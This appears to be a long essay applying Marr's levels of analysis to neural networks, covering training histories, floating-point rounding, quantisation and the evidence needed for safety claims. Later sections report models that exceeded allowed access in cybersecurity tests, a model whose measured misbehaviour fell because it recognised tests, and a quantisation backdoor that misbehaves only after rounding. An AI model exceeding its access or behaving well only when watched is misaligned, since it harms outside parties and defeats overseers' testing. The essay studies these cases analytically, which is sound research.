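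The proof assumes that training succeeds and does not describe how the network changes along the way. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers a theory of those changes for two-layer networks. For addition modulo 20, it predicts that a network will learn the waves one at a time, with a pause before each.

A change to the architecture can also affect the route. Networks trained on some of the pairs often get all of those right long before they can handle new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained transformers on 30% of the pairs for *p* = 113. When Yildirim fixed the length of the activation vectors, or made attention weight every token equally, accuracy on new pairs rose without the delay. On a different task, combining rearrangements of five objects, networks with fixed-length vectors got every training example right but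 did not generalise in any run. An architecture that suits addition may therefore not suit a task with a different structure.

### What a training history can reveal

The computer scientist Naomi Saphra compares networks to animals, whose traits often make sense only in light of their evolution. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra argues that researchers who examine only the finished network may invent a purpose for everything they find. Some features may be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects that never had a use.

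One example is a neuron in an image network that responds strongly only to cats. According to Saphra in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), networks performed better when researchers prevented them from developing these neurons during training, even though it seems natural to assume that the networks need them.

Removing a component from a finished network would not always show whether the network still needs it. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes hypothetical attention heads that a network relied on early in training and no longer needs, but which may have become so entangled with other components that removing them still does damage. This is a good reason to distrust ablation, but less of a problem for experiments that swap one piece of content for another. A general disturbance might make a model worse at naming capitals, but would be unlikely to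 change "Austin" to "Sacramento".

Training histories provide another kind of evidence, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. Saphra and colleagues found that a model trained to fill in missing words first developed one type of internal structure and then quickly improved at some difficult points of grammar.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed in more detail how models learn a single skill, matching a verb to its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They studied a Pythia model with a billion parameters and ten smaller ones that differed from one another only in their *random seed*, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. The larger model got both sentences right in 99.0% of pairs after 2,000 of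 143,000 training steps, but in only 94.8% at the end of training.

Although performance changed little, the circuit kept changing. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that accounted for at least half of the effect in two tests. One test replaced the neurons' activations with averages, and the other replaced them with activations from the matching sentence. The group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In the finished model, 18 neurons and one attention head were enough to capture the main route by which the subject affects the verb. Two other heads had carried this information early in training, and some of the neurons that sent their signal to those heads later sent it to the head used in the finished model.

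In Marr's terms, the implementation changed while the function stayed nearly the same, and the algorithm may have stayed the same too. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study of Pythia models by Tigges and others, which found that the algorithms for four tasks, including this one, stayed stable while the components changed. A list of the heads made at step 2,000 would have been outdated by the end of training, but a description of the algorithm might still have been correct.

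Other training histories also show early learning followed by reorganisation. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), the billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on a test of grammatical agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed stable up to 286 billion. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that most features in the models studied started to form around one point in training, and that more complex features started to form later.

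The results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) are harder to interpret. The paper measured how consistently the same components appear in circuits for different examples of a task. In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, consistency during the first 32 billion tokens of training was 44% to 67%, depending on the task. It later fell to between 7% and 19% for addition and to 7% or less for logic problems. But before the last stage of training, the model got only 2% of the additions right. The components that the addition examples shared early on therefore can't have been a working circuit for addition, and may have done something more general, such as recognising the format of the question.

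### When only the random seed differs

If two runs have the same objective, learning rule, architecture and data but reach different solutions, those factors can't fully explain either solution. Saphra describes text classifiers that were trained with different seeds and fell into clusters that generalised differently. Checkpoints from training showed that some runs moved to the better cluster while others got stuck, so the worse cluster wasn't just an earlier stage of the better one.

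In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, call for more research on training but take this problem seriously. They note that even sparse autoencoders can learn different features when only their seeds differ, so some variation comes from the researchers' tools. They also point out that averaging results over many seeds treats the differences between runs as noise rather than something to explain.

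Whether this decision is reasonable depends on how detailed the explanation needs to be. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites evidence that language models acquire skills in a broadly consistent order across seeds, model families and data mixtures. All ten of the smaller Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied learned agreement by step 2,000, with accuracies between 88.5% and 100%. Their circuits generally shrank afterwards, but in two runs the number of neurons in the circuit rose substantially during training. Likewise, the margin argument predicts that every neuron will have one frequency, but not which frequency a given neuron will have.

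Training can therefore explain what the runs have in common and perhaps how often they diverge, but we still have to examine a particular network to find out which solution it reached. The variation between runs helps with this work, because a structure and a way of generalising that occur together across many runs are more likely to be connected than a pair seen in a single model.

### Where a mechanism came from and what it does

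A network's learning history can explain why a mechanism exists without explaining how it works. Even if the margin argument fully explained the waves in a transformer, we would still not know whether the transformer multiplies coordinates or averages them, because the Clock and the Pizza both use waves. To describe how the agreement circuit developed, Yao and colleagues had to intervene on the model at each checkpoint, using the same kinds of test that researchers use on finished models. Their history therefore depends on analyses of what the network was doing at particular times.

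Saphra accepts most of this. In the 2023 essay, Saphra writes that causal claims require interventions, and that we can make some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, without observing training. Saphra proposes repeating an analysis on several checkpoints rather than replacing it.

We can understand how the model chooses between "is" and "are" by studying the finished agreement circuit, without knowing about the two earlier heads. But studying the circuit doesn't explain why the model learned it instead of another that would work equally well, or whether a change in the training data would have prevented it. Biderman and colleagues say that most interpretability research leaves out such questions. They propose measuring progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design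 training to produce the properties they want.

This standard is more demanding than Poggio's practical argument. Poggio thought some researchers would reasonably treat the ability to train a system as a sufficient explanation of it. For Biderman and colleagues, a recipe can work without explaining anything, because someone could find it by trying enough settings. In their view, therefore, successfully building a network is evidence of understanding only if the builder can say which parts of the recipe made it work.

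### A fourth level or a second system?

Poggio's paper ends with objections from two colleagues. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has a computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms of its own, and suggested placing it beside the system it produces, with three levels for each. Applied to modular addition, the suggestion looks like this:

| | The learner | The trained network |
|---|---|---|
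| Computational | Find weights that give low error without being too large | Add modulo *p* |
| Algorithmic | Gradient descent | Place the numbers on circles and combine the waves |
| Implementational | The software and chips that calculate and apply the changes | The neurons and weights that carry the waves |

This arrangement also separates the explanations of the waves by level. Morwani and colleagues gave a normative account of the learner by working out the best solution to its problem. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes the learner's steps, so it belongs to the algorithmic level in the same column. If learning were a single level above computation, both explanations would belong at that level.

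The other colleague, Joel Leibo, asked whether evolution is just another learning algorithm, in which case it would belong at Marr's algorithmic level. Leibo also doubted that anyone could completely describe a system at the level of learning alone. Gradient descent, like Q-learning in DQN, stops when training ends, so it doesn't describe how the trained network adds.

Nishihara's version is therefore better, and Poggio conceded that such alternatives might be more logical. Poggio mainly wanted to reflect what scientists now count as understanding, and for that purpose it matters little whether learning is a fourth level or a second system. The difference matters more when we evaluate a claim about a network. Evidence that gradient descent favours an algorithm makes it more likely that the network uses that algorithm, but we can confirm this only by examining the network.

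A language model is a product of learning by gradient descent, but it is also a learner when it works out a new task from the examples in a prompt. We can ask what problem it solves by learning from the prompt, which steps it takes, and which of its parts carry them out. This learning need not resemble gradient descent at any of these levels.

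## When do implementation details change what a network does?

A trained network's algorithm runs on chips that store each number with limited precision, so almost every step involves some rounding. If we have to know about the rounding to explain the algorithm, that counts against the thesis that the levels are independent. Marr accepted a moderate version of this thesis. He thought that each level offers a wide choice, and that explaining one level raises issues "rather independent of the other two".

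### The case against independence

In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, one side of a debate in *The Journal of Physiology*, Pillow (2024) accused Marr of favouring the computational level. Marr had written that we are likely to understand an algorithm more readily from the problem it solves than from the mechanism that carries it out. Pillow thinks this advice has worked mainly for easy problems. In 1948, for example, Jeffress worked out how an animal could locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, long before anyone had experimental evidence of such a circuit. Marr's own approach to vision did much worse at recognising objects, and systems that learn from large datasets overtook it. Neuroscientists have also made basic discoveries that no computational theory had anticipated, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal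 moves.

Pillow also doubts that the levels can be separated in a brain as they can in a digital computer. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that if you believe "the connection is the computation", as connectionists do, Marr's separation of algorithm from implementation is wrong.

Marr could have favoured the wrong level as a starting point for research and still been right that the levels are loosely coupled. For example, someone who discovers an algorithm by recording from neurons may be able to describe it without mentioning neurons.

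Máté Lengyel defended the levels in the same debate. *Three Levels of Analyses*, a University of Basel course page, describes his position as pluralistic and as extending Marr's insight to present-day computational neuroscience. A pluralist can use all three levels without ranking them, which would answer the charge of favouritism. But the levels still constrain one another, according to the same page, because the goal limits which algorithms are possible and neural tissue has to be able to run the algorithm.

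In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, Love (2015) argues that researchers need more than one level of analysis. He imagines a scanner that records every neuron at every moment, and argues that we could not learn how to teach a class or treat depression from its data alone. Complete recordings of artificial networks have the same limitation.

Behaviour alone can fail to show which algorithm produces it. Psychologists argued for decades over whether people sort objects into categories by comparing them with remembered examples or with an abstract prototype, because both theories fitted people's choices very well. Mack, Preston and Love then compared a model of each theory and found that brain activity better predicted the internal changes in the model that used remembered examples. Love concludes that this method removes the separation between the algorithmic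 and implementational levels.

This conclusion is too strong. Love's examples show that we often need to look at the level below to discover an algorithm, but they don't show that we need to do so to explain it. The experiment used evidence about the implementation to choose between algorithms, just as researchers examined activations to choose between the Clock and the Pizza. We can still describe the chosen algorithm without mentioning blood flow in the brain.

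Pillow grants that algorithm and hardware separate cleanly in digital computers. Trained networks run on digital computers, so Marr's levels ought to apply well to them.

### Sums that depend on their order

Many language models use *bfloat16*, a format with 16 bits for each number: one for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits are too few to represent odd numbers between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The order of addition therefore matters:

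(256 + 1) − 256 = 0

(256 − 256) + 1 = 1

Small numbers that would each be lost to rounding can also change a total if they are added together first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16. Adding 0.0016 to 1 leaves 1, and then adding 0.0027 still leaves 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to raise the total to about 1.008. In float32, which has 23 bits for the digits, the answer is the same in either order.

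A chip has many cores that work at the same time, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on how the cores divide the sum. Suppose a chip has to add 256, 1, 1 and −256 in bfloat16. The exact answer is 2. One core working from left to right gets 0, because bfloat16 rounds 256 + 1 to 256 each time. If two cores add two numbers each, one gets 256 + 1 = 256 and the other gets 1 − 256 = −255, so the total is 1. Real programs usually keep their running totals in more bits, which makes the errors far smaller, but the errors still depend on the order.

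### How a busy server changes the answer

Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability. Setting a number called the *temperature* to zero makes the model always take the most probable token instead. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but it often doesn't.

When a language model calculates its next token, the result normally doesn't depend on which core finishes first. If a server processes exactly the same set of requests again, it gets exactly the same numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) therefore rejects a common explanation for nondeterministic output, that cores finish in an unpredictable order.

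A server handles prompts from several users together, in a *batch*, and the set of requests in it keeps changing. When the batch is large, each core can work through whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may divide a single sum among several cores. The size of the batch can therefore change the order of addition, so other people's requests can alter a user's answer even though no information passes between the requests.

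Differences between runs are usually too small to matter unless two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" in one run. In another, it assigned 46.65% to "have" and 46.64% to "know", so it wrote "have" instead. Every later prediction was then based on a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slowed the server, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests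 took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the same fix to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

The model's knowledge of Feynman seems not to have changed between these runs. Both birthplaces are correct, and the model presumably recalled them by the same steps each time. The rounding determined which of two continuations it produced, when both were already about equally likely.

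### When noise affects a score

Wrong answers can also be nearly tied with right ones. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers also varied, by about 9,000 tokens on average. In float32, the standard deviation of its accuracy was zero. For models that don't reason at length, the standard deviations were below two points, probably because shorter answers contain fewer near-ties.

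On another set of problems, MATH500, the reasoning model's texts diverged at some point for more than 90% of problems in bfloat16 and for only 2.2% in float32. But these rounding differences hardly changed how many problems the model solved, and the standard deviation of its accuracy in bfloat16 was about one percentage point.

Yuan and colleagues also sampled the models' answers at random and averaged the results. Across different numbers of chips and batch sizes, the reasoning model's average AIME score in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 attempts at each problem and 0.4 points with 64. We would expect this if rounding affects which of its possible answers a model gives but not its average ability. Someone who tests a model on 30 problems, once each, could still mistake the effect of rounding for a difference in ability.

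The choice of number format has a similar effect, except that the effect is repeatable. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared bfloat16 with another 16-bit format on a small model, TinyLlama. Outputs were identical across runs in the same format but often differed between formats. Running the same bfloat16 weights in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic also gave different outputs, so the differences came from rounding during the calculation and not just from the stored weights.

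### When training amplifies the noise

Small errors matter more when the results feed back into the weights. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates a model's answers and another adjusts its weights. Both use the same weights, but they may add numbers in different orders and so compute slightly different probabilities for each token. The basic method for adjusting the weights assumes these probabilities are the same.

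When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in this way, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Making both programs calculate exactly the same probabilities prevented the collapse. So did leaving the rounding unchanged and weighting each answer to correct for the difference between the two programs' probabilities.

The second remedy changes the learning algorithm. According to the textbook, this change is unnecessary here because the model that generates the answers is also the model being trained. In practice, it is necessary because the two programs round differently. This is a better example for Pillow and Love than the answers about Feynman, because the arithmetic is needed to explain why one version of the algorithm fails and the other works.

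### Fewer bits for each weight

Developers also round the weights themselves in *quantisation*, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so many weights that were different become equal.

The usual check on a quantised model is whether it scores about the same as the original on a set of questions. Dutta and colleagues argued in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that this check can miss a great deal, because they found that answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar numbers, so the changes largely cancelled out in the total.

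Quantisation can also reverse a deliberate change to a model. Developers sometimes train a model further to make it forget private or copyrighted text. They try to preserve its other abilities, which favours small changes to the weights. Suppose this training moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.47. If quantisation rounds weights to the nearest multiple of 0.25, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's usefulness. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% after quantisation to 4 bits.

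An attacker can also exploit this rounding. In the same example, every weight between 0.375 and 0.625 becomes 0.5. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can train a model to misbehave, then remove the misbehaviour while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. The resulting model behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once a user quantises it.

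Unlike with the near-ties on a server, averaging over more attempts would not make the two versions agree, because they compute systematically different functions. A computational description that fits one version is false of the other on the questions that interested the researchers.

### A network that used the rounding

In all the cases so far, rounding interfered with a calculation that would have worked without it, but OpenAI built a network that depends on rounding. *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (OpenAI, 2017) starts from the fact that a layer is linear if it only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6. Networks therefore apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers. Without one, extra layers should not expand what the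 network can compute.

Arithmetic on a computer is not exactly linear, however. In float32, the smallest number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Computers can represent smaller numbers in a special way, but TensorFlow, the software OpenAI used, replaced them with zero in most operations. This is called *underflow*. If we write *m* for 2⁻¹²⁶, then

(2.5*m* − 1.6*m*) + *m* = 0 + *m* = *m*

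2.5*m* + (−1.6*m* + *m*) = 2.5*m* + 0 = 2.5*m*

The exact answer is 1.9*m*. Near this limit, underflow acts like a ReLU. A result of 0.6*m* becomes zero, but a result of 1.2*m* is unchanged, so doubling the inputs can change a zero result to a nonzero one, which no linear function can do.

OpenAI scaled a network's activations down until they were small enough to underflow. Ordinary gradient descent could not exploit underflow, because the software calculates slopes as if the arithmetic were exact. The researchers instead used *evolution strategies*, which make random changes to the weights, measure the results and move towards the changes that helped. These results come from the computer's actual arithmetic, so they include the effects of underflow.

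On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 92% of new digits correctly after ordinary training and 96.7% after training with evolution strategies and tiny activations. Accuracy on the training digits rose from 94% to more than 99%.

Reading only the network's equations would mislead someone about its algorithm and about which functions it can compute, because in the equations its three layers amount to a single linear one. The same weights should also work less well on a machine that kept the very small numbers, because most of the thresholds would disappear.

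### A mark left by the optimiser

A choice made in training can also affect a network's representations without changing what it computes. Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Apart from some details of how layers normalise these numbers, we could rotate the whole space of activations and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. In trained transformers, a few positions in the list often hold values far larger than the rest, even though this symmetry means that no position should have a special role.

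Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). They ruled out normalisation and rounding, and tentatively attributed the effect to *Adam*, which most developers use instead of plain gradient descent. Adam tracks the recent size of each weight's slope and divides that weight's step by it.

Suppose the slopes for two weights are 3 and 4. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 4. Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, because it divides each slope by its own size. If the axes are rotated so that the slopes become 5 and 0, plain gradient descent still moves in the same direction, but Adam moves only along the new first axis, which is a different direction from its earlier step. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, and the network it produces can depend on it too.

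*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by changing Adam to work on rotated gradients and changing the formula that attention layers use. Kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values in a collection are, fell from 1,657 to 3.1, close to the bell curve's value of 3.

The large activations also make quantisation harder. An error of 0.1 in a weight changes a sum by 0.05 if the activation it multiplies is 0.5, but by 6 if the activation is 60. Kaul and colleagues measured the damage from 4-bit weights with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between. A simple quantisation method raised perplexity by 3,565 in the ordinary model and by 0.3 in the modified one.

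Adam is part of the learner's algorithm, and the positions of the large values are part of the trained network's implementation, so one system's algorithm shapes another system's implementation. The large values need not change the network's own algorithm, but they help determine whether the network still carries out that algorithm after quantisation.

### Which cases refute independence?

| Case | What the detail changes | Kind of effect |
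|---|---|---|
| Batch size at temperature zero | Which of two nearly tied tokens the model writes | Noise around an unchanged algorithm |
| Different rounding in training and generation | Whether reinforcement learning succeeds | Noise that the learning algorithm has to correct |
| Quantisation after a model is trained to forget | What the model reveals | A changed function |
| Underflow in the linear network | Which functions the layers can compute | Part of the algorithm |
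| Adam and the residual stream | Where the large values are | None on the function until someone quantises the weights |

All of these cases except the last show that the machine can affect how a program runs. Chater and Oaksford had already called it absurd to claim otherwise. The last case, the sensitivity of language models to the order of examples in a prompt, is different because positional encoding is a designed part of the network rather than a side effect of its arithmetic.

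Marr's defenders can reply that he claimed the levels can be explained independently, which is compatible with a network's outputs depending causally on its chips. Whether an explanation needs to mention rounding depends on what is being explained. We can leave it out when explaining how a model produces Feynman's birthplace, but not when explaining why the model wrote "New York City" in one reply and "Queens, New York" in another. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, similarly notes that research at one level can often proceed, at least at first, without a full account of the others.

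This reply works well for noise, and it also works for quantisation, though for a different reason. An algorithm can have several implementations, but an attempt to reproduce it in a new format can still fail. If a quantised model outputs information that the original no longer produces, the two models compute different functions, and each needs its own explanation.

The linear network is the hardest case. Once we know about underflow, we can add the step "replace values below the threshold with zero" to the algorithm. Another machine could carry out the same step with gears, so the network is not a counterexample to multiple realisation. But nobody could have found the step without knowing how TensorFlow treats small numbers, so we cannot always work out a system's algorithm by studying only the problem and the program as written.

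But if the reply lets us count any detail that turns out to matter as part of the algorithm, no result could be evidence against the independence of the levels. To prevent this, we have to say in advance which behaviour an explanation covers and how much error it allows. The OECS raises the same question about people: whether an algorithm must reproduce the ideal function exactly, or may fall short of it because of limits such as the precision of the brain's representations.

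We can test whether an implementation detail matters by changing it. If someone proposes that a network adds by combining waves on several circles, we can run the network in float32, in bfloat16 and with 4-bit weights, and check each time whether the waves are still there and still determine the answer. If the explanation predicts the network's behaviour equally well in all three, it doesn't depend on the number format. If it fails only at 4 bits, we have learned how much precision the algorithm needs. OpenAI's linear network, by contrast, would get worse at recognising digits if it had more precision near zero, which would show that rounding was part of its computation.

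## Which level must an explanation reach to support a safety claim?

An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour in every number format can still fail on new kinds of input. This matters for safety because people use models in situations that developers did not test. Two networks with the same training objective can agree on every test and still behave differently in those situations.

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports on programs trained to play it on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the programs still got past the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

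This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with *capability misgeneralisation*, where the system becomes incompetent. The two need different remedies. Teaching a program to predict its jumps better can help if it keeps falling into pits, but if it is heading for the wrong place, the same training only makes it get there more reliably.

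Heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level had the same result on every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this can happen only if the training situations are not varied enough or they contain a stand-in for the intended goal that later diverges from it.

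A different training objective can reduce the danger. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in the other 1%, and collecting it earns one point. A program that only reaches coins at the end averages 0.99 points, and a perfect one averages 1. Training that gets within 1% of the best average could produce either. We can instead measure *regret*, the best possible score on a level minus the program's own. The first program has a regret of 1 whenever it misses the coin, so a method that minimises the largest regret on any level would reject it.

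*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In small simulated worlds, current regret-based methods did better than the standard method, though they did not always find the policy the theory describes. Even a perfect method would prevent goal misgeneralisation only in situations that the training process can generate.

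Now suppose we have a program that has collected the coin on every level so far. We might make four claims about it:

| Claim | What would support it | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| It collected the coin in our tests | A record of what it did | Part of the function it computes |
| It can't clear a gap of six squares | Failure despite serious attempts to get it across | The limits of what it can do |
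| It isn't just heading for the end of the level | Evidence of what it represents and how this controls its movements | Its algorithm |
| It never runs past a coin on any possible level | A check of every level, or a proof | The whole function, which usually requires knowing the algorithm and some of the implementation |

Developers and their critics make all four kinds of claim about language models.

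### "It did not do this in tests"

Many decisions need only a limited claim, such as that a model rarely gives dangerous medical advice to a certain kind of user. Behavioural evidence suits such claims well because it requires no theory of how the model works and covers the whole system, including interactions between parts that an explanation might leave out.

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 tests and *p* = 0.003, this is about 5%. A thousand tests without misbehaviour are therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.3%. But at a million conversations a day, a rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 cases of misbehaviour a day.

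The calculation covers only the situations from which the tests came. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. No formula for sampling error would have corrected that omission. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other incident as severe.

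The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of *misaligned* behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, attributes this result to the model having become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that was associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

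Here, evidence from inside a model changed the result of a developer's pre-release assessment. The rate in ordinary use could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests. It could also be lower, because changing activations can have side effects, which might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help to separate these side effects from the effect of suppressing test recognition.

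Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. We don't need to examine the model's internals to conclude from this that it sometimes takes such actions.

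Explaining why later models did better is harder. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Either could explain the improved scores, but only improved training gives us reason to expect better behaviour outside tests.

### "It lacks this ability"

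A claim about ability concerns the best a model could do, so a failed test is only initial evidence that the model can't do a task. It might have succeeded with a better prompt, more tools or more time. Testers can try all of these and also train a copy of the model on the task. If it still fails, the claim that the model can't do the task is fairly well supported for that model with those tools.

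The number of layers in a transformer sets a firmer limit on how many sequential steps it can carry out per token. But the model may be able to write out intermediate steps and read them back, so we can infer little from this limit about models that reason at length.

Tests of ability stop being informative once models do too well on them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the risk that AI could automate AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that scores on the company's best tests based on research tasks could hardly rise further. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

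METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report using extensive data that Anthropic had not published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because the models score near the maximum on the tests, people can accept the same scores and still disagree about how capable the models are.

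### "It is not pursuing a hidden aim"

A model with a hidden aim might behave well whenever good behaviour serves that aim. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this problem in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* about the system card for Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic reported its safety tests of the model. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but very little of this doubt came from the evidence in the card. The blogger suggested that a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model might have published much the same document.

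Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden aim. If it would pass the tests just as reliably with the aim as without it, a pass leaves the probability at 10%. Now suppose we have another method that detects 80% of hidden aims and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.022

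or about 2%. Such a method has to respond to something that differs between a model with the aim and one without it. If their outputs agree on every test we can run, we have to look for the difference in their representations and steps, which puts the question at the algorithmic level.

Researchers disagree about what to look for inside a network. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. The approach they favour, *representation engineering*, finds patterns that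 go with properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They say it has already made models more honest and harder to attack.

They also point to the alternative's poor results. DeepMind researchers spent months on a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so they were only part of the explanation. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

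This is a good argument about how detailed an explanation should be, but it stays at Marr's algorithmic level, since a pattern across thousands of neurons and a circuit of twelve nodes both explain how a system works. The weather comparison is also limited. Meteorologists can check a forecast against the next day's weather, whereas someone looking for a hidden aim may have no later observation that settles the matter in time.

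The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 for a more specific target, *propositional interpretability*, which means interpreting AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*. These are states such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain. He set the long-term challenge of logging these attitudes as a system runs.

The best reason to require more than a list of active features is that such a list does not show the system's attitude toward what the features represent. A feature for a coin could be active in a program that is trying to reach the coin and in one that is merely passing it. A feature for deception could be active when a model deceives someone, suspects that someone is deceiving it, or summarises a spy novel. The safety claim is about what the system is trying to bring about, so an explanation that identifies only topics is not enough to support it.

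We could test for an aim in CoinRun by finding the activations that encode the coin's position and replacing them with those for a coin somewhere else. If the program heads for the new position on many different levels, it steers by the coin, but not if it carries on to the end of the level. Nobody has an equally clear test for a language model, because its possible aims are not locations with coordinates. A swap might also work through a parasite feature, and several explanations may pass the same test.

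Some tools describe a model's activations in sentences, which seems close to the log that Chalmers wanted. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that we can't trace which part of an activation produced the description, and that the description might include thoughts the model never had. Such a description would need to be tested by intervention, just as a probe does.

Another way to judge a method is to test whether it helps researchers find a goal hidden in a model. In 2025, Marks and others trained a hidden goal into a language model, and other researchers who did not know the goal practised looking for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites this work as a model for the field. DeepMind's team counts extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which sparse autoencoders have proved useful.

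The organisers of an audit like this know the right answer, so they can measure how often each method succeeds, which they can't do with an ordinary model. The 80% detection rate in the calculation above could come only from such audits. But that rate would apply to goals that people planted, and a goal that arose by itself during training might have a different form. If the method detects only 30% of those, finding nothing would reduce the probability from 10% to about 7% instead of 2%.

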